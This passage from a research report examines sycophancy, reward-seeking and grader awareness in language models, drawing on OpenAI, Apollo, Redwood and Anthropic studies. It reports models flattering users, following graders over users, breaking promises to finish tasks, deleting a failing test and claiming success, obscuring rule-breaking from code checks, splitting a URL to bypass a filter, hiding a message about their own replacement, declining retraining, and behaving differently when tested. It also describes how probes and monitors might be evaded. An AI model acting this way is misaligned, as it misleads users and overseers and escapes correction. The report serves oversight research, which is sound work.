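A clearer case from ordinary use came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

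The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving fresher data and the use of memories from past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

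OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem partly because none of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly checked whether the model would help malicious users. Other automated tests had good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was likely to favour any change that training on the same ratings had produced. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive user results, and later acknowledged that this was the wrong decision.

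The company then promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the user trial looks good. Its account does not cover the model's internal reasoning, and a general shift toward agreeable wording could explain all the behaviour it describes.

### More predictable text after approval training

Approval training also changes how much a model's activations reveal about its upcoming words. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared base models with their approval-trained versions. They trained probes on activations from a late layer of Llama 2 7B to predict tokens one to three places beyond the next one. The probes were more accurate for the approval-trained version on text that each model had written itself.

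This could mean that approval training strengthens planning, but Li and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the trained model writes more predictable text. On average, it gave its most likely next token a probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base model. The base model's activations also predicted the trained model's future words better than the trained model's activations predicted the base model's future words. The researchers didn't change any activations to see whether the output changed, so the study doesn't establish either of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning.

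When the researchers sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, the approval-trained models repeated long passages word for word, in the same order, with more varied text in between. On average, a quarter of the answers to a prompt shared at least one passage about as long as a sentence. The base models didn't show this pattern, even when the researchers adjusted the sampling to make the overall variety of wording similar.

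Li and colleagues call these passages *anchor spans* and suggest that they work as an implicit outline. A model rewarded for a whole answer benefits from returning to text that it can continue reliably. But the training made the models worse at predicting people's writing, and further training on that writing didn't close the gap with base models. The outline could be a plan in the model's activations or a template that the model follows one phrase at a time.

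### Where sycophancy shows up inside a model

*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) studied sycophancy by comparing questions asked plainly with the same questions accompanied by a user's opinion. Copying late-layer activations from the plain version into the version with the opinion reduced sycophantic answers by 36% in a Llama model. Copying in the other direction raised the rate to 47%. These activations therefore help to cause the behaviour. But the copying may simply have removed or inserted the user's opinion, so the result doesn't distinguish a model that predicts how the user will react from one that has learned to repeat any opinion in the prompt.

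*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) describes a similar two-stage approach. The researchers train probes on layers and individual attention heads to distinguish sycophantic answers from others, then steer the model along the directions the probes find.

In models that reason in writing, agreement with the user seems to build up as they reason. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) used activations to predict whether a model would end up agreeing with the user. Accuracy was only 55% to 68% at the end of the prompt, but rose by 8 to 18 percentage points over the course of the reasoning. In one Llama-based model, predictions from activations were 15.2 points more accurate than predictions from the written reasoning, while the gap in Qwen models was much smaller. The activations evidently contain something that the text doesn't reveal, but a probe can't show whether it is an expectation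 about the user or just a growing commitment to one answer.

### A habit of style or a model of the rater

Shallow habits can explain most of these results. Training can make praise, confidence and familiar phrases more likely without the model representing anyone's reaction. The favourite-colour experiment shows that even targeting can work this way. Liking red has nothing to do with being easy to manipulate, so the model needed only to learn that one sort of reply scores well when red appears in the notes. The anchor spans and the general flattery in GPT-4o also look like habits. Some sycophancy may predate approval training, since base models learn from text in which people often agree with each other.

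The evidence that a language model represents its rater is that its behaviour depends on whom it is talking to and what that person can see. Because the opening messages were identical, Williams's model had to infer the kind of user from the conversation. Models also applied what they had learned in new settings. One trained only on advice chats lied consistently about failed bookings. Another, trained on therapy chats and given a scratchpad, cited the user's character as the reason for its advice. This evidence is not decisive, because the model could have learned which replies tend to come from gameable users, and a general habit of giving good news would also produce false booking confirmations.

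A better experiment would test cases where the two explanations predict different behaviour. For example, researchers could take the model that learned to target people who like red and give it a user who likes red but has just reacted angrily to flattery. The model should keep encouraging the user if it relies on the colour, but stop if it predicts the user's reaction. They could also tell the booking assistant that this customer can see the error message. It should then admit the failure if it lies because it expects the lie to go unnoticed, but keep reporting success if it does so out of habit. They would need to check that an equally long but irrelevant note has no such effect, and that the model isn't just taking the new information as an instruction to be honest. Separating the user from whoever does the scoring would help with that, and tests for reward-seeking use the same idea.

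An equivalent test inside the network would find a representation of what the user can see and change it without changing the representation of the user's opinion. The model should then hide or admit different things, even though the prompt is the same. Research on sycophancy hasn't yet settled simpler questions. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) notes that earlier work left open whether a model uses the same mechanism when a user states an opinion as when the user merely asks, "Are you sure?" A shared mechanism would suggest something more general than copying the user's words, but it could still be a simple tendency to give in to the user.

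## Measuring from behaviour whether a model works for its grader

Suppose one coding assistant writes working code because the user asked for it, and another does so because it expects a grader to run tests. As long as the tests reward working code, the two write the same programs and get the same scores, so further training on such tasks won't favour one over the other. Their behaviour differs only when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

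In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues built a test around such conflicts. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They change a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and measure reward-seeking by how much the model's behaviour changes. A "belief" here is information that the model acts on as if it were true. The grader can be whatever scored the model in training, an evaluation, or a monitor that watches a released model. The result applies only to the kind of task tested, since a model might follow its grader when it writes code and ignore it in conversation.

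### What models write about their graders

Reading a model's chain of thought would be simpler than measuring its behaviour. In the OpenAI post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. They report that metagaming increased during part of the reinforcement learning used to train o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The increase appeared in games and tests of ability as well as in tests of alignment.

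Højmark's team give examples from the same training run. In one, the user asked for an odd number, but metadata in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint explicitly disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader. In another, a model found a grading script in its workspace and added irrelevant text-processing code because the script checked for it.

The researchers chose these transcripts because they were clear, but the behaviour was common on tasks designed to bring it out. An early and a late checkpoint wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so at least some of those actions came without any written mention of a grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite a June 2026 evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its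 intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

Written reasoning can mislead about whether a model works for its grader. A model may think about its grader at length and then do what the user wanted. It may also act on a belief about the grader that it never writes down, and researchers have found signs of grader awareness in activations when the text contained none. Metagaming need not lead to cheating. According to the discussion in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a sceptical look at the metagaming transcripts, successful reward hacking stayed very low over this stretch of training.

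### Training two copies on opposite claims

Another simple approach is to put the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it. But the model may not believe an odd claim, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular way of writing loops. It may also recognise the prompt as a test and choose whatever it thinks the evaluator wants.

Højmark and colleagues therefore used *synthetic document finetuning*, which means further next-token training on invented documents that treat some claim as true. The model then carries the belief in its weights, and the test prompt doesn't have to mention a grader. Their *contrastive* version works as follows, taking Python's list comprehensions (a compact, one-line way to build a list) and ordinary loops as the example:

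1. Write a description of a world in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another in which these preferences are swapped.
2. Have a language model expand each description into blog posts, internal memos, news articles and other documents. The team used about 4,600 documents for each party's preference.
3. Train copy A of the model on the documents from one world and copy B on those from the other.
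4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, and count how often each writes comprehensions.

If copy A writes many more comprehensions than copy B, the model is following the grader's preference. The researchers repeated the test with two other choices that don't affect whether code is correct: whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch errors or let the program stop. They also tested the grader's preference against that of OpenAI's leadership and against an invented EU law on coding style. The law served as a control because a model has little reason to follow it.

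The documents describe what each party wants but never how AI models respond, because a model might otherwise imitate the models in the documents. The researchers also matched the amount of text about each party, so that a model would not favour the grader just because the documents mentioned it more.

They report most results as a difference in log-odds. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the shares of programs in which copies A and B use comprehensions, the gap is

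$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_A}{1-R_A} - \ln\frac{R_B}{1-R_B}$$

Percentages can hide a strong preference when a habit is already very common or very rare. A model that uses double quotes 98% of the time can increase its use by only 2 points, however strongly the grader's preference affects it. The log-odds scale gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, so going from 50% to 60% is a change of 0.4, while going from 89% to 99% is a change of 2.5. But the scale can exaggerate small differences at these extremes, so the researchers also checked their main result in percentages.

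### Why one party alone gives a confounded reading

An earlier version of the test planted a belief about only one party. This failed because models used what they learned about that party to guess what others wanted. The researchers call this *belief transfer*. For example, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, so it wrote comprehensions to please them.

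The same thing could happen with a model that aims only to help its users. If it learns that graders reward comprehensions, it might reasonably infer that users like them too. Giving users the opposite preference rules out this explanation, provided the model recalls both preferences when it writes the code.

To check whether the contrastive test correctly identifies whom a model works for, the team built three model organisms from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They told the model to act on behalf of one party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. They kept the attempts in which it did, rewrote the reasoning in those attempts to present this loyalty as the model's own aim, and trained a separate copy on the results for each party.

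On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party for all three models. When the grader's preference conflicted with users', the model trained to please graders followed the grader by a margin of 81 percentage points on comprehensions. The result was less clear for the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader in these conflicts on three of the four sets of tasks.

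Højmark's team point out that gpt-oss-120b had favoured the grader before this training, and that the training moved it toward users on every set of tasks. This is a good reason to trust changes in the gap more than its absolute size. A gap might be positive partly because the documents about graders are more persuasive, but that less easily explains why the gap grows between two versions of a model when the documents stay the same.

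These checks are also easier than the real problem. The model organisms learned to favour one party from a fairly small set of examples that contained explicit reasoning about pleasing it. A preference that develops during large-scale reinforcement learning might be less explicit and harder to detect.

### The o3 checkpoints

The researchers applied the test to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover the different parties, coding choices and directions, then measured coding style on 14 sets of tasks.

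On average, the checkpoints favoured the grader more as training continued. The estimated probability that the grader's lead grew was nearly 100% over each of users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to anyone's preferences.

The increase was clear on the short Python tasks, but results were mixed on a set of longer programming exercises. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the model had come to favour the grader over users more strongly was only 17%.

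The team also tested a choice that matters more than quotation marks. In *Broken Promises Coding*, a model needs a restricted tool to finish its task, but to get access it must promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. It then has to choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task.

One copy learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The rates come from about 300 attempts each, and the last two columns are arithmetic from those rounded rates:

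| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | About 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | About 4.2 |

Swapping the planted beliefs about doubled the odds that the early checkpoint would break its promise, and multiplied the odds for the late checkpoint by about 68. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, also produced a small gap early in training and a large one later.

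The late checkpoint already broke promises before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Reading that the grader rewards finishing barely changed how often it broke them, while reading that the grader rewards honesty greatly reduced it.

Both early copies broke fewer promises than the early checkpoint had before the document training, even the copy that learned that the grader rewards finishing. The researchers suspect that training on so many documents about honesty made both copies think about it more. Comparing the two copies removes much of this shared effect, but the 40% and 24% are not good estimates of how often the original checkpoint would break promises under each belief.

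The o3 that OpenAI released is a later version than these checkpoints. In the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a commenter notes that the released model scored lower than both, and suggests that it had been through safety training by then. That training might have reduced the tendency or only made it less visible. The rise also comes from a single training run, so another model might develop differently.

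### Models trained to cheat on tests

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave Højmark's team two more models to evaluate. Redwood had rewarded them for passing software tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. Højmark's team hadn't trained either model, so they provided a fairer check than the team's own model organisms.

For comprehensions on the short Python tasks, gpt-oss-120b's average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had separately formed the impression that its version of gpt-oss-120b reasoned more openly about reward, which fits the larger increase.

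Training on cheating seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general. A narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't explain why they changed their coding style, because the documents never mentioned editing tests.

However, the document training also changed how the model cheated. Afterwards, the gpt-oss-120b cheater edited test files in only 2% of attempts, the same rate as the ordinary model after document training. It still cheated in another way, passing a deliberately impossible test 39% of the time (compared with 16% for the ordinary model), often by writing a special case for that test's input. The method measures a retrained copy, which may differ from the original in more than its beliefs.

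### What the test can miss

The models often failed to use what they had learned from the documents. When asked directly, the o3 checkpoints could nearly always say what the grader preferred. But on the ten sets of tasks with an ethical or safety conflict, they rarely mentioned any planted preference in their reasoning. Even among the longest chains of thought, the early checkpoint mentioned a planted preference about 1% of the time and the late checkpoint about 11%.

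The late checkpoint might therefore have followed the grader more often only because it remembered the documents more often. To test this, the researchers kept only attempts in which the model correctly recalled at least one party's preference and didn't mix any up. The gap still grew, but filtering left very few attempts from early in training on many tasks and none on some.

A harder problem is that almost all the preferences mentioned were the grader's, at least on the four sets of tasks where the researchers counted mentions by party. The checkpoints could usually state the other party's preference when asked. One late checkpoint used single quotes because it remembered that the grader liked them, but it didn't mention that OpenAI's leadership preferred double quotes. That isn't clear evidence that it chose the grader over the leadership. Requiring the model to recall only one preference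 doesn't solve this problem.

Højmark's team argue that selective recall can be a sign of what a model cares about. A model they trained to please OpenAI's leadership recalled EU law's preference only 27% of the time when it had also learned the leadership's opposing preference. When they trained it on the EU documents alone, recall rose to 100%. The model could clearly learn the fact, so the competing preference must have interfered. This supports their explanation, but doesn't show that recall works the same way in o3.

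The researchers also ran the simpler version of the test, which states both parties' preferences in the prompt. Both o3 checkpoints usually followed the grader, but the late one did not do so consistently more often than the early one, and in some versions it did so less often. Five other tests in which the model could find or read about the grader also gave mixed results: the early checkpoint scored higher on two, the late one scored higher on two, and they tied on one. The late checkpoint did not write more often about trying to satisfy a grader, although it searched for grading files more often on tasks that made this possible.

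The team's preferred explanation is that the late checkpoint more often recognised these prompts as tests. This clearly happened in some transcripts. The reasoning of GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, included the possibility that a stated grader preference was a trap. In one version of the prompt, adding one line that hinted at a hidden test turned its preference for the grader into a slight preference against it.

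But clear cases were rare in the o3 checkpoints, and the late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general. The researchers expected reward-seeking to rise, and document training found a rise when the other measures didn't, which they count in its favour. That is reasonable if the other measures are distorted, but the case would be stronger with another measure that nobody had chosen or adjusted with the expected answer in mind. The researchers also had to revise their documents and training method many times to get reliable results, so finding no gap in a new model might only mean that the documents hadn't worked.

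Models could eventually recognise tests that use document training, too. A program searched about 80,000 attempts for signs that a model suspected the planted information was a test, and people who checked the strongest candidates confirmed one case. A model could still have doubts that it didn't write down, and a more capable one might notice that its beliefs had been changed. Most of the tasks were also short programming problems, which are very different from weeks of independent research.

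### Open models before and after reasoning training

Evidence from other developers' models makes it less likely that o3 was an unusual case. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Across eight kinds of task, they measured how often a model scored well by doing something its users or developers didn't want.

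The rate rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% relative to the earlier model. DeepSeek's R1 did this 56% more often than V3, the model it came from. The smallest increase was in an OLMo model whose earlier version had already learned from other models' written reasoning. Averaged across the pairs, the rate roughly quadrupled on coding tasks and rose by 43% on other tasks.

A higher rate of exploitation doesn't by itself show that a model is thinking about its grader. In one task, the instructions file is empty, and a model can pass a loose automatic check by inventing an answer. It might do this out of a habit of always submitting something. Some earlier models also struggled to get far enough to cheat, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability.

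Two of the tasks come closer to testing reward-seeking because they vary what the model could gain or lose. In one, a customer-service model must send every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers compare how often it leaves out the link for angry and friendly customers. In the other, an email assistant decides whether its user should read a message that recommends replacing either the email assistant itself or the user's assistant for Slack, a workplace chat program. If the model hides only the message about its own replacement, filtering out advertisements can't fully explain its behaviour.

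All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort exploited the tasks more often at high effort, though the difference was within the margin of error for three of them. Giving models a way to abandon an impossible task, or telling them not to use a particular exploit, made exploits much less common but did not eliminate them.

### Does reward become a target?

These results bear on an old disagreement about whether a system trained by reinforcement learning to get reward will come to want reward. Many people have assumed it will. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those need not involve any thought of reward.

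Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is probably attending to the rubbish and the bin, so the reward strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button, because pressing it would only train the robot to press it more.

Turner also rejected the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. If putting rubbish in bins earns the reward, training selects for that just as strongly. As with the dust-collecting robot in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, you can't identify the robot's goal from its score alone.

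The main reply is that this balance changes when a model trains on many different tasks. Learning to put rubbish in a bin doesn't help a model solve a maths problem, but working out what the grader will reward helps with both tasks. Højmark and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to strengthen that strategy because it earns reward under almost any grader. Turner considered a version of this argument in 2022 and replied that training on many tasks also strengthens the activities that earn the reward, so wanting reward is only one possible result.

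Another part of Turner's case is weaker for language models. The robot begins without any idea of reward, so early training has none to strengthen. A language model learns about graders, rewards and AI training from text before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since acknowledged that he overlooked this. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, but still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to make reward a model's main goal.

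The o3 results suggest that this training produces more than task-specific habits. The researchers planted the preferences after the reinforcement learning, and the late checkpoint applied them to code and promises. A habit could explain this only if it were something like "do what graders reward", which counts as reward-seeking by the researchers' definition.

Turner's remaining, narrower claim concerns whether a model would reliably choose reward over completing the task when it could have only one, and whether it would interfere with the reward signal. Inventing a shortcut that passes the tests doesn't count as either behaviour. Nor does choosing single quotes to please a grader, because the model still writes the program the user asked for.

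Breaking the promise isn't conclusive either, because it lets the model finish its task. The late checkpoint might want approval for its own sake or to avoid being changed by further training. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, so their test can't distinguish between them.

The checkpoint that gave an even number when the user wanted an odd one comes closer to Turner's criterion, because it gave up the task for the reward. But the prompt contained the grader's rule, so the model might have thought it overrode the user's instruction. A stronger test would introduce the rule through documents and let the model choose between a correct answer that gets no marks and a useless one that gets full marks. To meet Turner's full criterion, the model would also have to try to alter the score itself.

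## Reading activations for reasoning the model does not write down

During training, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable, `No_macro_used=True`, that the script never used. The model's text did not mention a grader. Researchers ran a tool that turns activations into short descriptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that one description, on the tokens of the line setting that variable, was "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

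Behavioural tests, such as training two copies of a model on opposite claims, can show that a model tends to follow its grader, but not whether it represented a grader on a particular occasion. Reading its activations might reveal this, even when the model writes nothing about a grader. Researchers also read activations to look for *evaluation awareness*, a representation of being in a test. A model that recognises safety tests may behave better in them than it does with customers.

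Much of the public evidence comes from system cards, the long reports that Anthropic publishes with its models.

### The order of work

Anthropic's procedure changed from model to model during 2026. The best parts of it combine into this sequence:

1. Sample episodes at random from the whole of training. Episodes that already look suspicious are good for finding examples, but they can't give a rate.
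2. Screen the chain of thought and the answers for written mentions of a grader. Count episodes separately if their prompts mention grading, because a model that has just read about a grader will naturally represent one.
3. Read the activations at random tokens in the model's own text, and have a judge decide whether each reading concerns a grader. A second judge, who also sees the surrounding text, sorts the awareness into *nominal* (the model represents that a grader exists) and *exploitative* (it adapts its actions to how they will look to the grader).
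4. Repeat the reading with a different kind of tool, and on real use, where there is no grader.
5. Suppress the representation and see what changes in the output. Do the same with a meaningless direction for comparison.
6. Run the same measurements on a series of checkpoints.

Step 2 takes little effort, but a model could in principle pass it by hiding information in its choice of words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a test for this. Researchers trained one copy of the base model on about 9,000 samples of written maths reasoning from an earlier checkpoint, and another copy on paraphrases of those samples. The second copy should have done worse if the original wording contained a code that helped with the maths, but the two did about equally well. This makes a hidden code in maths reasoning unlikely, though the test can't detect reasoning that the model doesn't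 write down.

Developers should also keep probe readings out of the reward. A model that loses reward whenever a probe responds might learn to represent the same information in a form the probe can't detect. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (one model with two sets of safeguards) that it never trained directly on probe scores. It did sometimes fix training problems that the probes had revealed, but that puts much less pressure on the model to evade the probes.

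### Probes made from pairs of prompts

The simplest reader needs only two prompts. To build one for Mythos 5, researchers recorded the activations at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of a version that added "in a training episode and will be graded on its correctness". The difference between the two is a direction, $v$. The score for a token $t$ with activations $h_t$ is

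$$s_t = \frac{(h_t - \bar h)\cdot v}{\lVert h_t - \bar h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average over all the tokens collected. The score is close to 1 if the token's activations differ from the average in the same way that the graded prompt differs from the plain one. It is close to 0 if the two differences are unrelated.

The prompts differ in more than grading. The longer one also mentions training and correctness, so a high score might only mean that the text resembles a programming exercise. The researchers tried several wordings, which mentioned style, a language-model judge or exploiting that judge, so one odd phrase is less likely to explain the result. But every wording contained "in a training episode", so they could all be biased toward anything that looks like training.

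A probe can also detect something other than what its name suggests. A probe that Anthropic built to detect boredom flagged an episode in which Mythos 5 found the finished solution in a project's history, copied from it and presented the choice as ordinary engineering.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A *sparse autoencoder* works like the transcoders in the Qwen-3 experiments, except that it approximately rebuilds the activations it receives instead of reproducing the output of one part of the network:

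$$h_t \approx \sum_i f_{t,i}\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction that the autoencoder learned, and $f_{t,i}$ measures how active that feature is at token $t$ (usually zero).

During Opus 4.8's training, Anthropic flagged episodes in which a worrying feature reached the top 1% of its values on a comparison set. This threshold would flag about 1% of ordinary episodes for each feature, so the number of flags doesn't measure how common a problem is. The researchers also examined episodes they already knew were bad. In one, the model described an image that wasn't there. Nothing in its written reasoning admitted this, but a feature that stands for missing attachments was active.

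An autoencoder can also lack a feature for the concept researchers are looking for. In another training episode, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. Descriptions of its activations mentioned grading at roughly 10% of the tokens. Features for knowingly breaking rules were also active, but Anthropic found none for grader awareness and suspected that its autoencoders were too small to have learned one.

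The researchers tried again with Mythos 5 and still couldn't measure grader awareness this way. They suggest that the concept may combine too many simpler ones for a single feature to represent, or that their labelling missed the feature. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after the check had failed.

### Tools that turn activations into sentences

An *activation oracle* is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about activations given to it as input. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes activations without being given a question. One network, the activation verbaliser, writes a short description of the activations at a token, and a second network reconstructs the activations from that description. Training favours descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate.

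These tools can describe ideas that no single feature or probe captures, such as a worry about losing marks for deleting a test. They can also describe things that aren't there. A description can help rebuild the activation and still contain false details, and an oracle might mention a grader mainly because the question did. Anthropic cautions that even an accurate NLA description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

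In one simulated conversation, an auditing program asked Mythos 5 whether it would consent to retraining. The model calmly declined and ruled out sabotage, but the descriptions of its activations included "weighing sabotage to avoid its own dissolution of awareness". Because the conversation was about the model's autonomy, the verbaliser that wrote the descriptions may have supplied a familiar story about AI resisting its makers. Anthropic warns against treating the description as the model's real position.

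Other descriptions may only restate the text. In one test, Mythos 5 had instructions not to access the internet directly. It split a web address into fragments to get it past a filter, but its visible reasoning described this as checking whether the network was reachable. The NLA output was "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". Anthropic reads this as evidence that the model internally represented the step as getting around the restriction. Anthropic may be right, but a programmer who saw only the command would describe it the same way.

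Researchers could learn more from a description that goes beyond the text if they could trust it. In another episode, the model had to search a collection exhaustively but stopped after one attempt. The descriptions mentioned running out of tokens, although a counter in the conversation showed 2.43 million left. A mistaken belief about the budget would explain the early stop, but researchers can't tell from the transcript whether the model held that belief or the verbaliser made an error.

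### An audit with a known answer

Such tools are easier to judge on a model organism, because its makers know what they trained it to do. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues made one whose objective was to get high ratings from reward models. They first trained it on invented documents describing flaws in reward models, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these flaws and conceal its objective. The model also exploited other flaws that appeared only in the documents, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviors it was trained to perform.

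Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included examining sparse autoencoder features, trying unusual prompts and searching the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it didn't find the objective.

This is good evidence that access matters, but weaker evidence for reading activations in particular. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, and the data contained documents that described the flaws explicitly. An objective that arose by accident during approval training would leave no such documents. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill or luck.

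### Evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

Released models have no known correct answers to check the verbaliser's output against, so Anthropic compared tests with real use. The tests were automated audits, in which one model invents a scenario and plays the user while the model under test responds. The researchers removed conversations whose set-up mentioned testing, then ran the verbaliser at the colon after the word "Assistant". This colon marks the start of the model's turn, and the model often stores information about its coming reply there.

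The model showed no sign of evaluation awareness in 83.0% of its turns, while 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% had some sign, usually without any written mention. About 29% of conversations contained unwritten awareness in at least one turn.

For comparison, the researchers read about 2,700 turns from 465 real coding sessions inside the company. Seven turns, or about 0.3%, had signs of evaluation awareness, and the model did not write about it in any of them.

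The gap is large, but the audits also involved more dramatic situations than the ordinary coding sessions. In one audit, a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium through a shopping assistant. In another, a credit union customer hinted at suicide. A verbaliser that tends to write "safety test" whenever a situation is dramatic would produce much the same gap. Anthropic acknowledges that false signs of evaluation awareness could be more common in high-stakes real use.

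A probe for evaluation awareness agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. Anthropic (2026) used both tools to read 300 tokens per conversation from Mythos 5, then asked the model how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three measures could distinguish audits from real sessions and rose as the scenarios became more suspicious, but the correlations between them were small.

The methods disagreed most about audits that researchers built from employees' real coding sessions. On these, the probes gave scores similar to those for genuine sessions, while the NLA and the follow-up question indicated markedly more awareness of being tested. An auditor who used only the probes might have concluded that the model couldn't tell these tests from real work.

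### The 5% figure for Claude Opus 4.8

Grader awareness differs from evaluation awareness because training does contain graders, so a model that represents one is usually right. To measure how often Opus 4.8 represents a grader without any prompting, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of its reinforcement-learning episodes. The researchers ran an NLA on 50 random tokens from the model's turns in each episode, and a Claude-based classifier judged every description the NLA produced.

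About 5% of episodes had signs of grader awareness that the prompt hadn't suggested and the model never wrote down. Exploitative awareness appeared in 0.5% of episodes, including some whose prompts mentioned grading, where some attention to the grader is unsurprising.

In the written reasoning, about 0.1% of episodes contained speculation about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's intent. Most of the 5% is bare awareness, so comparing it with this figure does not show that the model hides 50 times more than it writes. The 0.5% is a closer match, though the two measurements still use different definitions.

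Reading 50 tokens can miss a lot. If a model represents its grader at a share $p$ of its tokens, the chance that at least one of 50 random readings lands on such a token is

$$1-(1-p)^{50}$$

This is over 99% when $p$ is 10%, as in the episode with the deleted test, but only 39% when $p$ is 1%. A brief thought about the grader as the model chooses between two solutions would usually go unnoticed, so Anthropic thinks 5% could be an underestimate.

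But false alarms accumulate in the same way. Suppose that the verbaliser and classifier together wrongly report a grader at one token in a thousand, and that these errors are independent. Then 50 readings would flag about 4.9% of episodes even if the model never represented a grader. An error rate of one in a thousand is hard to rule out. In the Mythos Preview comparison, which used a different model and looked for evaluation awareness, about three in a thousand readings from real work were positive.

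Anthropic has some confidence from other early experiments that the awareness isn't just an artifact of the NLA, but it doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. The arithmetic supports that caution, and an auditor would want the error rate per token, measured on text where a grader is irrelevant, before relying on the 5% figure.

### Coding environments that invite pleasing the grader

The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives better evidence because it compares kinds of training environment. An environment is a set of tasks with the tools and grader used for them. Anthropic divided its coding environments into two groups, one with a higher risk than the other that the model would exploit a language model acting as grader. The researchers studied a version of the model that differs from the released one in ways they consider important, so the results may not apply exactly to the released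 model.

Both kinds of awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost nowhere else. Anthropic plots the rates but does not state them in its text. A commentary on the card by the company Digital Applied (2026) puts hidden awareness at about 24% of training episodes in the high-risk environments, with 6% exploitative. These second-hand figures are best treated as approximate.

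The probe results agreed with the NLA's. Scores were higher in the high-risk environments, and within those they were higher on the episodes the NLA had flagged. Random errors by the verbaliser wouldn't produce this pattern, but a shared bias might produce it if the tasks in the high-risk environments look more like graded exercises and both tools respond to that appearance.

The researchers then repeated the measurements on checkpoints. In the high-risk environments, nominal and exploitative awareness both increased over training, with nominal awareness increasing more. A program that monitored the chain of thought for references to nonexistent instructions also flagged more episodes as training went on, though far fewer than the NLA did.

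Base models already learn about graders from text, so finding the concept of a grader in a finished model doesn't show that approval training contributed to it. A rise in that concept during reinforcement learning, concentrated in the environments where pleasing a judge earns the most reward, is harder to explain without approval training.

### What changed when researchers suppressed the representation

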